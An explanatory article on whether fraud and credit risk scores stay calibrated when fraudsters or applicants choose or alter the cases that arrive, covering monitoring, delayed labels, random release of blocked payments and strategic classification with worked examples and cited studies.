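# Calibration claims for risk scores when adversaries choose which cases arrive

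## What a calibration claim says and what it assumes

A risk score is a statistical model's numerical estimate of how likely a case is to turn out badly. Banks score loan applications for default, and payment companies score card purchases for fraud. A score is calibrated when cases turn out badly about as often as it predicts, so that about 2% of cases with a score of 2% turn out bad. Developers check this on past cases, so calibration describes an average over the mix of cases that arrived during the period they checked. If the mix changes, the score can become miscalibrated even though the model is the same. This happens most easily when someone who profits from bad cases, such as a fraudster, can find out which kinds of case get low scores and send more of them.

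### Scores, thresholds and the cases that arrive

Several payment companies publish what their scores mean. According to MaxMind's *Overall risk score*, a help page for the company's fraud-screening service, a score of 20.00 means that a transaction has a 20% chance of being fraudulent, and a score of 0.10 means a 0.1% chance. On the payment processor Worldline's scale, 10 means a 10% probability of fraud and 90 means 90%. Both are calibration claims because they tie each score to a frequency that a merchant could in principle count. Stripe, another processor, claims less. Its *Transaction risk prevention* describes the score as a risk level from 0 to 99, with 65 and above labelled elevated and 75 and above labelled high, and warns merchants that payments rated normal can still be fraudulent.

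Merchants use thresholds to act on scores. MaxMind's *Set thresholds for risk scores* gives a basic scheme in which the merchant accepts payments that score 5 or lower, rejects those that score 50 or higher, and has a person review the rest. A score band is the set of cases whose scores are equal or fall in the same narrow range. The low bands matter most here because payments in them usually go through without further review.

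European payment law uses the same arrangement. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets payment providers skip strong customer authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the customer's phone) for low-risk remote payments. To use this exemption, a provider must combine several risk factors into a score for each transaction and keep its overall fraud rate for that type of payment at or below a reference rate. Payments with low scores therefore get lighter scrutiny, which gives fraudsters a reason to seek low scores.

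The natural distribution is the mix of cases that arrives when nobody chooses them in response to the score. It includes fraudulent payments made with stolen cards, as long as the thieves would have sent the same ones without the model. For fraud models the idea is partly a fiction, because a new model usually replaces an older one that fraudsters had already adapted to. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026) assume in *FraudFox*, a fraud-detection method from Amazon, that fraudsters will change their behaviour in response to the company's past decisions. The natural distribution is still a useful reference point because it is roughly what a developer hopes a historical data set represents.

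### Calibration as a frequency at a given score

Let X stand for the features of a case that the model receives, such as the amount, the device and the delivery address. Let S be the score that the model computes from X, and let Y equal 1 if the case turns out bad and 0 otherwise. The score is calibrated when, for every value s that the model gives out,

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s.

*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025), a survey of the theory, describes a predictor as calibrated *under a distribution*, meaning a particular joint distribution of features and outcomes. Everyday statements omit this qualifier, but the same scores may be badly wrong under a different distribution.

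The way developers produce calibrated scores shows this dependence. After training a model, they take held-out cases with known outcomes and fit a curve from raw scores to observed frequencies. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression fits any curve that never falls. *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026) uses both methods because random forests, a common type of fraud model, often give probabilities that are systematically too high or too low. The fitted curve is right for the mix of cases in the held-out set, which is the only mix the procedure uses.

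Calibration is useful because it lets people act on a score as though it were the true probability. Gopalan and Hu prove that treating a perfectly calibrated score this way maximizes expected payoff among all ways of deciding from the score alone. Suppose a merchant earns $4 on an honest $100 sale and loses $100 on a fraudulent one. Accepting a sale is profitable on average when the chance of fraud is below 4/104, or about 3.8%. If a calibrated score is 2%, the merchant should accept, and will earn an average of 0.98 × $4 − 0.02 × $100 = $1.92 per sale. Both the theorem and this profit calculation assume that cases come from the distribution on which the score is calibrated.

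Calibration guarantees little about individual cases, because a model that gives every case the average risk is perfectly calibrated. About 0.015% of card payments by number were fraudulent in 2024, according to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank. A model that scored every card payment at 0.015% would have been calibrated for that year but useless for detecting fraud.

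Less extreme models have the same weakness in a milder form. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond Calibration*, point out that P(Y = 1 | S = s) is the mean of the true risks P(Y = 1 | X) over all cases with score s. In their example, a calibrated model gives a group of people a 60% risk of cancer, but the group could contain one subgroup in which everybody has cancer and another in which 20% do. If the subgroups are the same size, the average is 60%. They found that researchers often mistake a calibrated score for each individual's true risk.

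*Is this Model Reliable for Everyone?* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) uses separate names for the two properties. Moderate calibration means that outcome frequencies match predicted risks among cases with similar scores. Strong calibration means that they match in every possible subgroup. Practitioners usually test for moderate calibration. Strong calibration is very hard to verify because the number of subgroups grows with every added variable while the number of cases in each shrinks.

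Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of how far a model departs from calibration. An evaluator sorts cases into bins by score, finds the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of cases that turned out bad, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes that ECE is zero for a model that always predicts the base rate. ECE can also be substantially biased and depends on where the bin edges fall, so *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) treats it as a secondary measure. The averaging is a bigger problem for low bands, because it can hide a large error in a small band. A band that holds 1% of all cases and is wrong by 13 percentage points adds only 0.13 points to the ECE. Reporting the largest gap in any bin would expose that band, but only if the failure had already occurred in the test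 data.

Calibration is separate from ranking accuracy, which is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, dividing every calibrated score by ten would ruin the calibration and leave the AUC unchanged. A vendor who reports only a high AUC has therefore given no reason to believe that about 2% of the cases scored at 2% are bad.

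### Band error rate and miss rate

Reports often confuse two error rates that describe what gets past a threshold. The band error rate is the share of cases in a low score band that turn out bad, P(bad | low score). The miss rate is the share of all bad cases that score below the threshold and pass, P(low score | bad). When the band covers everything below the threshold, the band error rate is also called the false omission rate. According to RDocumentation, a reference site for the R programming language, this is the opposite conditional probability to the miss rate, not its complement, so the two do not add up to one and knowing one does not give the other.

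The miss rate and the band error rate can differ greatly. *Explainable and Adaptive Machine Learning for Fraud Risk Detection* (2026), a study of digital banking in Bangladesh, reports a model that caught 527 frauds, or 42.36% of the total, at its chosen threshold. It also flagged 192 honest transactions, or 0.523% of the honest ones. These figures imply about 1,244 frauds, of which the model missed 717, for a miss rate of 58%. Those 717 were among about 37,200 transactions that scored below the threshold, so the band error rate was 1.9%. A bank could truthfully advertise that 98% of the transactions it let through were honest, even though the model missed most of the fraud.

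Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(bad | low score) = P(low score | bad) × P(bad) / P(low score).

When bad cases are rare, P(bad) is tiny, which keeps the band error rate low however high the miss rate is. A processor that approved every European card payment would have a miss rate of 100% and a band error rate of about 0.015%. A calibration claim about a low score is about the band error rate, not directly about the miss rate, which is the figure that matters when a single missed case can do great harm.

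### Ten thousand payments with a score of 2%

Suppose a model gives 10,000 payments a score of 2%. Of these, 9,000 have a true risk of 0.5% and the other 1,000 have a true risk of 15.5%. The safer payments produce 45 frauds and the riskier ones 155, for a total of 200, or 2%. The score is therefore calibrated, and an auditor who compared scores with outcomes would find nothing wrong.

Now suppose an intermediary handles payments for many shops and can choose which processor gets each one. It works out that the processor using this model treats all 10,000 alike, and sends that processor only the riskier kind. Every payment still has a score of 2%, but 15.5% of them are fraudulent. The merchant from the earlier example goes from making $1.92 a sale to losing about $12 a sale. If the intermediary is less thorough and riskier payments make up a share w of what it sends, the band error rate is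 0.5% + 15w%. The calibrated 2% is the value at w = 0.1, which was the share when calibration was measured.

Fraudsters can also leave the ordinary payments alone and add their own. If they get 300 fraudulent payments into the band, it holds 500 frauds in 10,300 payments, or 4.9%. That is past the merchant's break-even point of 3.8%, and each sale now loses about a dollar. In general, let a be the share of arrivals in the band that are adversarial, and suppose all of those are bad. The remaining 1 − a are ordinary cases and go wrong at the calibrated rate s, so

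band error rate = (1 − a)s + a.

Here a is 300/10,300, or 2.9%, and the formula gives 0.971 × 2% + 2.9% = 4.9%. Since the expression equals s + a(1 − s), for small s the adversarial share adds almost one for one to the error rate. The relative increase is therefore largest for the lowest scores. About 208 added frauds double the error rate of the 2% band. In a band of 10,000 payments with a score of 0.1%, about ten are enough, and 300 would raise the rate to 3%, thirty times the score. A score of 2% is rather high compared with an average card fraud rate of 0.015%, and many of the payments that pass without further review will be in bands where far fewer added frauds would double the error rate.

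The miss rate also changes, but by a different amount. Suppose the 2% band is the only one that passes, and the system stops another 300 frauds in the natural distribution because they score above the threshold. The miss rate starts at 200 in 500, or 40%. After the fraudsters add their 300 payments, it rises to 500 in 800, or 62.5%.

A rise in fraud need not involve any strategy. If fraud doubled everywhere and the new frauds looked just like the old ones, the band would hold 400 frauds in 10,200 payments, or 3.9%. Statisticians call this label shift, meaning that the share of bad cases changes but the distribution of features within each class stays the same. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) describes how to handle it by reweighting the two classes. A developer who knew that fraud had doubled could restore calibration by doubling the odds at every score. The 300 payments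 are harder to correct for because the fraudsters put them all in one low band, which multiplied fraud there by two and a half and left it unchanged elsewhere.

*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) describes adversarial detection as a setting where malicious cases usually drift rapidly while benign ones stay comparatively stable. The paper's method therefore ties each threshold to the share of benign cases that score above it, instead of estimating a probability of harm. Fraudsters cannot easily invalidate this calibration because it concerns only honest customers, but for the same reason it does not measure how much fraud gets through.

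### Selection, hidden information and manipulation

A strategic actor is a person or firm that responds to the score by changing which cases it sends or how they look. Its effect on a calibration claim depends on whether P(Y = 1 | X), the risk at given features, stays the same.

Selection means choosing which existing cases to send, without altering them. The intermediary may select on features that the model receives. For example, the riskier payments may all go to parcel lockers, and the model may have the delivery address but use it poorly. Sending only locker payments changes how often each X occurs but not P(Y = 1 | X). Locker payments are fraudulent 15.5% of the time both before and after selection. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), on the validation of credit models, calls this covariate shift and contrasts it with concept drift, in which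 the relation between features and outcomes changes.

The standard remedy for covariate shift is importance weighting, which counts each past case in proportion to how much more common its features have become. Locker payments were a tenth of the band and are now all of it, so each counts ten times and every other payment counts zero. The reweighted history gives the correct answer, 15.5%. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, the method works if the risk at given features has not changed and the old data cover the features that now arrive. The evaluator must also know the new mix, which an actor can change again next week. However, selection on visible features cannot push the band error rate above the highest true risk in the band. It also could not hurt a model whose score equalled P(Y = 1 | X) for every case, because no band would then contain a riskier kind of case to select.

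Hidden information removes that ceiling. It is anything the actor knows about a case that is not among the model's inputs, such as that the card is stolen. Suppose the 45 frauds among the 9,000 safer payments have the same features as the 8,955 honest payments. Someone who knows which cards are stolen can then send payments that look exactly like these but are all fraudulent, so P(Y = 1 | X) rises from 0.5% towards 100% for the same features. Importance weighting fails because the weights depend only on X, which has not changed. Even a score exactly equal to the old P(Y = 1 | X) would no longer be calibrated. More training data of the same kind would not help, because it would still lack the information that separates the fraudulent payments from the honest ones.

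Manipulation means changing the features of a case so that its score changes. A thief whose purchase would have scored 40% might pick a smaller amount and a delivery address near the cardholder's home, and get 2%. The purchase is still fraudulent, so it raises P(Y = 1 | X), the fraud rate among cases with the new features. The relation between features and risk can stay the same if the change also alters the outcome. For example, a loan applicant who pays off debts to score better may really have become a safer borrower. Honest people also manipulate. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024), a study of how people respond to a decision threshold, both qualified and unqualified applicants adjust their features to cross it, and some overshoot or fall short.

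Aggregate statistics seldom show which of these has happened, or whether any has. In 2024, European payments that skipped strong authentication because a provider had judged them low-risk had higher fraud rates than average. The rate for remote card payments was 0.08% to 0.09% of value, against 0.033% for cards as a whole, and the rate for remote e-money payments was 0.142%, against 0.018% for e-money as a whole. The EBA and ECB suggest that fraudsters may be targeting payments that could fall under commonly used exemptions, and the EBA's press release (2025) says more firmly that new types of fraud often target exempt transactions. This is plausible, but the comparison does not establish it, because the average for cards includes in-person purchases, which are safer, and some of the gap would exist even if fraudsters were not targeting exemptions. Without the scores, these figures cannot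 show whether the providers' models were miscalibrated from the start or fraudsters later learned how to get payments into the low-risk bands.

P(Y = 1 | S = s) depends on who is sending the cases, so a calibration claim is incomplete until it specifies a population. Researchers and practitioners disagree about which population to use. It could be the cases arriving this month, with calibration measured again as they change, or the cases that will arrive once people have responded to the score. It could also be every mix in a family of possible mixes, or the worst mix a capable adversary could produce.

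## The case for monitoring and retraining in fraud scoring

Fraud teams at payment companies and online shops usually treat recent traffic as the population that matters. They measure the model on live payments, watch for changes, refit the scores often, and use fraud losses to find where a score is wrong. On this view, a calibration claim only has to hold for a short time, because the team will replace the model before the claim is badly out of date.

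The economic argument for monitoring and retraining is strong. Take the earlier merchant, who loses $100 on each fraudulent sale, and suppose that the 10,000 payments scored at 2% are one week's traffic. If fraudsters add 300 frauds a week to that band, the merchant loses another $30,000 each week. Without having to predict the attack, a team that corrects the score after one week limits that loss to $30,000, while a team that takes nine weeks loses $270,000. Since the merchant can't lose much more than the price of the sale on any single payment, the total damage depends mostly on how fast the team reacts.

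Fraud losses are also easy to see. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) point out in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* that these losses appear as a dollar figure on a loss statement, while the cost of turning away honest customers is diffuse and delayed. A team that follows its losses may therefore block too many honest customers, but it will watch the low score bands, where the costly errors are frauds that got through.

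### Natural drift, adversarial drift and the speed of adaptation

Drift is a change over time in the cases that arrive or in how their features relate to outcomes. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021), a research agenda from Booking.com, distinguishes natural drift from adversarial drift. Natural drift has causes unrelated to the detector, such as holidays, the COVID-19 pandemic or a redesigned checkout page. Adversarial drift comes from fraudsters trying to beat the detector. When an attack fails, they modify it until it works and then use it more. This tends to change the data gradually, whereas a new checkout page changes it suddenly. Fraudsters also occasionally retry old attacks to see whether the company still catches them.

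Recent industry accounts describe abusers adapting quickly. At Stripe's 2026 conference, Witt, Bakouch and Meltzer, in *How AI changes the fight against fraud*, said that gibberish email addresses and inconsistent names no longer give away fake accounts, because abusers now use generative AI to produce convincing sign-up data. Witt, who works at the coding-tool company Cursor, said that Cursor did not charge for requests that ended in an error and counted cancelled requests as errors. Users learned to cancel just before the end and keep the finished code, and instructions for doing this soon appeared on GitHub. Lin and Wang, in *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse*, report that Stripe's models detected 6.2 times as many abusive free trials in February 2026 as in November 2025, although better detection could explain part of that rise.

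Companies have also become faster at updating their models. Between February and August 2022, criminals sent millions of tiny payments through Stripe to find out which stolen cards still worked, a practice known as card testing. At the peak, Stripe blocked more than 20 million attempts a day. Its engineers cut the time needed to launch an improved model from a day or two to an hour or less. Faster launches, a new model and rate limits together halved the number of attacks that got through, without blocking a larger share of legitimate payments. According to Stripe's *How we built it*, training its main fraud model now takes less than two hours, and the team meets weekly to discuss new kinds of fraud.

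Other systems make updating automatic. *SHERLOCK* (2025), an e-commerce risk system, starts retraining when a seven-day measure of its performance falls 5% below its previous stable level. In a 90-day record, performance took about a week to recover after retraining. *SR-Fraud* (2026) describes a payment-fraud system that adds verified rules every week, between updates of the underlying model.

According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, Stripe's detection rate for card testing rose from 59% to 97% when it first used a new neural network trained on payments. This supports the case for replacing models, but it is not evidence about calibration. Card networks do not label card testing, so Stripe had to develop its own labels, and the reliability of the detection rate depends on their accuracy.

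Retraining on newer data does not always restore performance. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) compares a fixed fraud model with retrained ones over four successive periods. It uses the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are fraudulent with the share of frauds that the model flags. The fixed model's score fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Retraining helped in every period, but the best retrained model reached only 0.22 in the last. Some of the decline may reflect a lower fraud rate, since F1 tends to fall when fraud becomes rarer.

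### How FraudFox re-weights risk scores

FraudFox, which Amazon uses in production, adapts without retraining the models beneath it. It takes several risk scores, x₁ to xₖ, and combines them into one probability of fraud:

y = g(w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ), where g(u) = eᵘ/(1 + eᵘ).

The weights w determine how much each score counts. When the outcome of an order arrives, FraudFox compares it with the predicted probability and adjusts the weights:

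new weights = old weights + aK(z − y).

z is 1 for a fraudulent order and 0 for an honest one. K comes from an extended Kalman filter, a method for tracking a changing quantity through noisy measurements, and makes the adjustment larger when the weights are more uncertain. The number a controls forgetting. When a = 1, each outcome reduces the uncertainty in the weights, so later outcomes move them less. When a is above 2, each outcome increases that uncertainty, and recent orders count for more.

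FraudFox also learns more from orders near the boundary between passing and investigating. Butler and colleagues observe that fraudsters probe for gaps, and they expect fraudulent orders to cluster just below this boundary. An order at distance D from the boundary gets weight βe^(−αD), where α and β are adjustable constants, so distant orders have little influence.

The boundary itself comes from comparing expected profits. Amazon should pass an order of price v when its probability of fraud is below

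(c + f + vm) / (v(m + d) + f),

where c is the cost of an investigation, f is the cost of bothering an honest customer, m is the profit margin and d is the share of the price lost to fraud. If c and f are $5 each, the margin is 10% and a fraud loses 90% of the price, the limit is 19% for a $100 order and about 11% for a $1,000 order.

The published evidence is limited. One chart shows lower fraud losses after Amazon introduced FraudFox, but without figures. A synthetic test used two scores, one nearly perfect and the other nearly random, and swapped their quality at step 30. A fixed combination of the scores kept making large errors, while FraudFox recovered, and recovered faster with forgetting. The swap happened only once, so the test did not include an opponent who responds to the new weights.

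Neither result shows that FraudFox keeps its scores calibrated. The team chooses among candidate settings by how many investigations they require and how many dollars of fraud each investigation catches. The candidates also differ in the ratio of fraudulent to honest orders used for updating. Changing that ratio shifts the predicted probabilities even if the real fraud rate is constant, which matters because the boundary formula treats the score as a true probability.

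### Late labels and missing labels

Monitoring and retraining need outcomes, which researchers call labels. Suppose a thief uses a stolen card to buy a television. If the model blocks the payment, nobody disputes it, and the company never finds out whether it was fraudulent. If the model approves the payment, the cardholder may notice the charge a week later, or two months later, and dispute it. Until then, the company's records do not distinguish the charge from an honest purchase.

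Manapat, a manager at Stripe, explained the consequences in a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*. In the example, the company builds a model on 31 December using only payments made before the end of October, which leaves 60 days for disputes to arrive. The validation data are therefore already two months old when the model goes live.

Blocking causes a different problem when the company trains its next model. Manapat described repeating the procedure a year later and getting much worse results. Fraudsters had adapted somewhat, but Manapat attributed most of the decline to the first model. It had blocked many frauds before anyone could confirm them, so the new training data contained fewer frauds. In the abstract for an earlier version of the talk, Manapat adds that a new model trained on such data is biased towards the fraud that the old one missed. A team that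 watched only its validation results could mistake the effect of its own blocking for adversarial drift.

Some teams try to detect drift before the labels arrive. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from American Express that uses statistical process control, a technique from factory quality checks. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) tests label-free monitoring on about 590,000 transactions, with simulated label delays of 30 to 180 days. The monitoring detected every injected drift that changed the mix of features but missed drift that changed only the relation between features and fraud, which happens when fraudsters copy honest customers closely.

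Even a visible change can be too small to trigger an alarm. Many financial firms use the population stability index, which adds up (p − q) ln(p/q) over all score bins, where q is a bin's old share of cases and p its new share. Solozobov gives 0.2 as the usual threshold for a significant shift. Suppose the 2% band holds 10,000 of a million payments and fraudsters add their 300. The fraud rate in the band more than doubles, but the band's share of payments rises only from 1% to 1.03%, and the index is about 0.00001.

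Another approach is to estimate a model's current error rate from its own probabilities. For payments scored at 2%, the estimate will be 2% however many are fraudulent. Solozobov notes that this method depends on the model being calibrated, and drift destroys that calibration.

### Releasing a random share of blocked payments

Stripe dealt with the missing outcomes by letting through a small random share of the payments it would otherwise have blocked. Suppose the model would block 1,000 payments, the company releases 50 of them at random, and 30 of the 50 turn out to be fraudulent. Each payment had a 1 in 20 chance of release, so each released payment stands for 20. The company estimates that 30 × 20 = 600 of the 1,000 were fraudulent.

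In general, each released payment is counted 1/p times, where p was its probability of release. A payment has probability p of being released and counted 1/p times, so on average it counts p × 1/p = 1 time. The weighted total is therefore correct on average, as long as the company records p and never sets it to zero.

This also lets the company estimate its miss rate. If disputes reveal another 150 frauds among the payments that the model approved, there were about 750 frauds in all, and the model missed about 20% of them. Without the release, the company would know about the 150 but not whether they were most of the fraud or a small part of it. With a sample of only 50, the 95% confidence interval for the number of frauds among the 1,000 runs from roughly 460 to 740, which puts the miss rate between about 17% and 25%.

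The same weights correct the training data. If each released payment counts 20 times, the next model can learn about the kinds of fraud that the previous model blocked. The company can also use the released payments to test other policies, for example by estimating what would have happened if it had blocked only payments scoring above 62 instead of 50.

Letting fraud through costs money, so Stripe released fewer payments as the score rose. Most releases were near the threshold, where the outcome was least certain. At a score of 100, the release rate might be 1 in 10,000, so a single released payment would count as 10,000 payments in the estimates. Stripe's 90-day estimates jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the window. Repeated attempts with one card also break the assumption that cases are independent, so Manapat recommends releasing or blocking a whole checkout session together.

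### Attacks that arrive before the labels

Randomly releasing some blocked payments reveals their outcomes, but every measurement still describes people who sent payments weeks ago. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that past labels alone cannot guarantee anything about current risk. Any procedure that approves payments automatically can use only the features, scores and outcomes known so far. Two situations can match in all of that data, yet none of the newly approved payments is fraudulent in one and all of them are in the other. The procedure will act identically in both, so no one can guarantee a fraud rate below 100% among those payments without an assumption about how risk changes.

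Deng's assumption is a maximum rate of change, L:

current fraud rate ≤ past fraud rate + L × average age of the evidence.

The fraud rate in the merchant's 2% band can rise by 1.8 percentage points before it reaches the break-even rate of 3.8%. A 30-day sample that ended 60 days ago is 75 days old on average. With evidence that old, even ignoring sampling error, the merchant can be sure of staying below break-even only if the fraud rate rises by no more than 0.024 points a day, or about 0.17 points a week. The 300 added frauds raised the rate by 2.9 points, and the fraudsters could have sent them all in one day.

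For natural drift, a company can choose L from several years of its own data. That is much less safe for adversarial drift, because fraudsters decide how fast to move. They do face practical limits, since fraudsters control a payment's features only indirectly, through what they do on the site, as Tax and colleagues point out. But Tax and colleagues also list as an open question whether there is any bound on how badly calibration can fail under adversarial drift. Frequent retraining shortens the time an attack works, but it also gives fraudsters a new model to probe, and whether this cycle ever settles down is a separate problem.

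Random release also covers only high scores, while fraudsters aim for low ones. In the earlier example, about 600 of the 1,000 blocked payments were fraudulent. If fraudsters learned to get 300 of those frauds approved, the estimate from the released sample would drop to about 300, which could look like a fall in fraud. But the model would be missing 450 of 750 frauds, and its miss rate would have tripled from 20% to 60%.

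### Disputes as labels for low-scored payments

Fraud teams can reasonably reply that they do not need to sample approved payments, because disputes eventually label them. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022), a study of bias in models that influence their own future data, likewise notes that a company never verifies the cases it blocks but eventually learns whether the cases it passes were fraudulent. In the example above, disputes would reveal all 450 missed frauds if every cardholder complained. The company could then calculate the band error rate from every payment in the band. Card issuers also set deadlines for disputes, so the wait has a known limit.

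For stolen cards, the main weakness of monitoring is delay. Cardholders dispute fraudulent charges because they lose money, can see the charge on a statement and get a refund for reporting it. Other abuse of the same payment systems has no such victim. Someone who opens many free trials uses up the company's computing power, but no cardholder complains. A customer who runs up a monthly bill without intending to pay may make a valid first payment, and the problem appears only when the later charge fails.

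In several other fields, approved cases may never get a label. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, note that insurers typically investigate only the claims with the highest predicted probability of fraud. If an insurer pays a false claim with a low score, the claimant has no reason to report it, and the insurer may record it as honest. In content review, *PinSieve* (2026), which describes a system for sorting content by quality, reports that many items passed automatically stay unlabelled, so its miss rate has to come from audits weighted by inverse probability. Smugglers who get through passenger screening do not report it, and people who get dangerous instructions past an AI safety classifier usually don't either. In these fields, an organisation can retrain every night and still learn almost nothing about its low score bands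 unless it checks some of those cases itself.

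## The case for predicting how people respond to the score

Monitoring and retraining correct a score only after people have exploited it. A designer can instead predict, before publishing a rule, how people will change what they submit, and choose the rule that works best after those changes. Computer scientists call this strategic classification. It depends less on outcomes collected after launch, because the designer fits the rule to cases from a time when nobody had a reason to manipulate them. But the designer needs a model of what people can change and how difficult or expensive those changes would be.

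### A game with two moves

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes the problem as a game. The designer first publishes a rule that accepts or rejects each case based on its features. Each person then sees the rule and may change their features, which takes money or effort. The paper opens with the example of a school that considers the number of books in the parents' home, because that number correlates strongly with success at school. Books are cheap, so parents who learn of the rule can fill an attic with unread ones.

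Acceptance is worth 1 to the person and rejection −1, so getting from rejection to acceptance is worth 2. Someone with features x whom the rule would reject finds the accepted features y with the lowest cost c(x, y), and changes x to y if that cost is below 2. The designer's payoff is the share of people the rule classifies correctly after these changes. The correct answer depends on the original features, so for a family that owned 50 books and bought another 50, it is still based on 50 books.

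The best rule is easy to find when costs are separable, which means that

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}.

In the simplest case, each set of features requires a fixed amount of effort. A person who moves to features that require more effort has to make up the difference, and moving to features that require less takes no effort. Hardt and colleagues prove that the designer can then consider only rules that accept all features above some effort level t, without losing accuracy. People choose the accepted features that require the least effort, so only that minimum affects who is accepted. The algorithm tries different values of t on past cases and keeps the one that would leave the fewest errors after people respond.

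Separable costs are a strong assumption. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that they make moving between any two sets of features free in at least one direction, and calls this unrealistic. For example, if one borrower has large savings and a short work history and another has the reverse, one of them must be able to imitate the other at no cost. For general cost functions, Hardt and colleagues prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it in every case unless P = NP.

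### One feature and a threshold

A small example shows what a correct prediction can and cannot fix. A lender scores applicants on a single feature x, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an applicant's true risk of default is 1 − x. Before anyone responds to the score, a score of 1 − x equals each applicant's true risk, so it is perfectly calibrated. The lender approves anyone with x of at least 0.6, that is, a score of 40% or lower. Suppose that no applicant finds it worthwhile to raise x by more than 0.2 to get approved, and that raising x does not change their risk.

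Everyone whose true x is between 0.4 and 0.6 now reports 0.6. Their score is 40%, but their true risks range from 40% to 60% and average 50%. The lender approves 60% of applicants instead of 40%, and the default rate among those approved rises from 20% to 30%.

A lender who foresees this can move the threshold to 0.8. Applicants with a true x between 0.6 and 0.8 then raise their reported x to 0.8, and nobody with a true x below 0.6 can reach it. The lender approves exactly the people it wanted, and the default rate returns to 20%. However, the calibration claim is still false. Applicants who report 0.8 have a score of 20% but an average true risk of 30%, and the average score over all approved applicants is 15%, below their 20% default rate.

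No choice of threshold fixes this. If people can raise x by up to r, those who report exactly the threshold have an average risk r/2 above their score, wherever the threshold is. The lender could relabel the score at 0.8 as 30%, which would make the average correct for as long as the threshold stays there. But applicants with risks of 20% and 40% would still report the same x, so a second lender that wanted only applicants with risks below 25% could no longer pick them out, as it could have from the original scores. Good applicants are also worse off, because someone with a true x of 0.7 meets the lender's standard but has to pay to raise their reported x by 0.1 to be approved.

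Some organisations cannot move the threshold but can send borderline cases to a person. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) studies a similar example in which x is spread evenly between −2 and 2, people with positive x are qualified, and the classifier accepts anyone at 0 or above. If people can raise x by 1, unqualified people between −1 and 0 are accepted, so a quarter of all decisions are wrong. Now suppose the classifier abstains on any case between −1 and 1. Qualified people in that range move up to 1, unqualified people can't reach 1, and only the quarter between −1 and 0 goes to review. If each error counts as a loss of 1 and each review as 0.2, the average loss falls from 0.25 to 0.05. Raising the threshold to 1 would remove every error without any reviews, so in this example abstaining helps only because the threshold can't be moved.

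### A field test with phone users in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tested this approach on real people, to their knowledge for the first time, in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. They modelled the experiment on digital credit, in which lenders score loan applicants by how they use their phones. An earlier version of the paper, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), cites a Bloomberg report of a scammer who spent months using 30 SIM cards to study one lender's approvals, then took $30,000 in a day.

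The team worked with the Busara Center for Behavioral Economics in Nairobi and gave 1,557 smartphone owners an app that recorded calls, texts and other phone use. Because financial regulations ruled out real loans, participants earned money according to what their phone use suggested about their income, intelligence or other characteristics.

The first stage measured the cost of changing each behaviour. Participants had no reason to change anything in some weeks, and in others the team offered each person a randomly chosen reward for one behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings for every incoming call. The model assumes that changing a behaviour by an amount d costs ½cd², so a person who earns β per action will add β/c actions. The estimates of c, in US cents per squared action, were 0.035 for a text sent and 0.48 for a call made. A reward of one cent per action would add about 29 texts a week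 but only two calls.

People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. Someone at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. These differences harm prediction more than the average change does. If everyone sent 29 extra texts, the designer could subtract 29 from every count and lose no accuracy. But if some people send 20 extra and others 40, people whose counts used to differ can end up with the same count.

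The team then fitted two kinds of rule. The standard one used LASSO, a common method that fits a linear formula and drops weak predictors. The manipulation-resistant one chose a constant α and weights β to minimize the average of

(y − α − β′(x + C⁻¹β))²,

where y is the payment the team wanted to make, x is the person's natural behaviour and C holds the estimated costs. The term C⁻¹β is the predicted change in behaviour, so the calculation takes into account that a larger weight gives people more reason to manipulate.

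For income, the LASSO rule added 0.625 cents per call made and 0.065 cents per text received, and deducted 0.395 cents per text sent. The resistant rule kept most of the weight on calls, at 0.542 cents, because calls are harder to fake. It cut the deduction for sent texts to 0.107 cents, ignored received texts, and deducted 0.121 cents for each evening text.

In the second stage, Björkegren and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a rule and either told them only what it was meant to predict or showed them the exact formula with an earnings calculator. The team measured the root mean squared error, the typical gap between the payment a person received and the one the team wanted to make. For income, with the formula revealed, the error was $3.68 under LASSO and $3.48 under the resistant rule, which is 5% lower. With the formula hidden, the errors were almost equal, at $3.55 and $3.53.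 On data from weeks without incentives, the resistant rule's error was only a cent higher.

Across all the characteristics tested, Björkegren and colleagues report that revealing the formula worsened the standard rule's performance by 23% and the resistant rule's by 9.3%, with standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points. This is good evidence that a designer can predict ordinary people's responses well enough to improve a rule, but weaker evidence about fraud. Participants had a week to respond and a few dollars at stake, and phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so both rules predicted income poorly. The experiment also measured squared error, which can fall without the score becoming calibrated.

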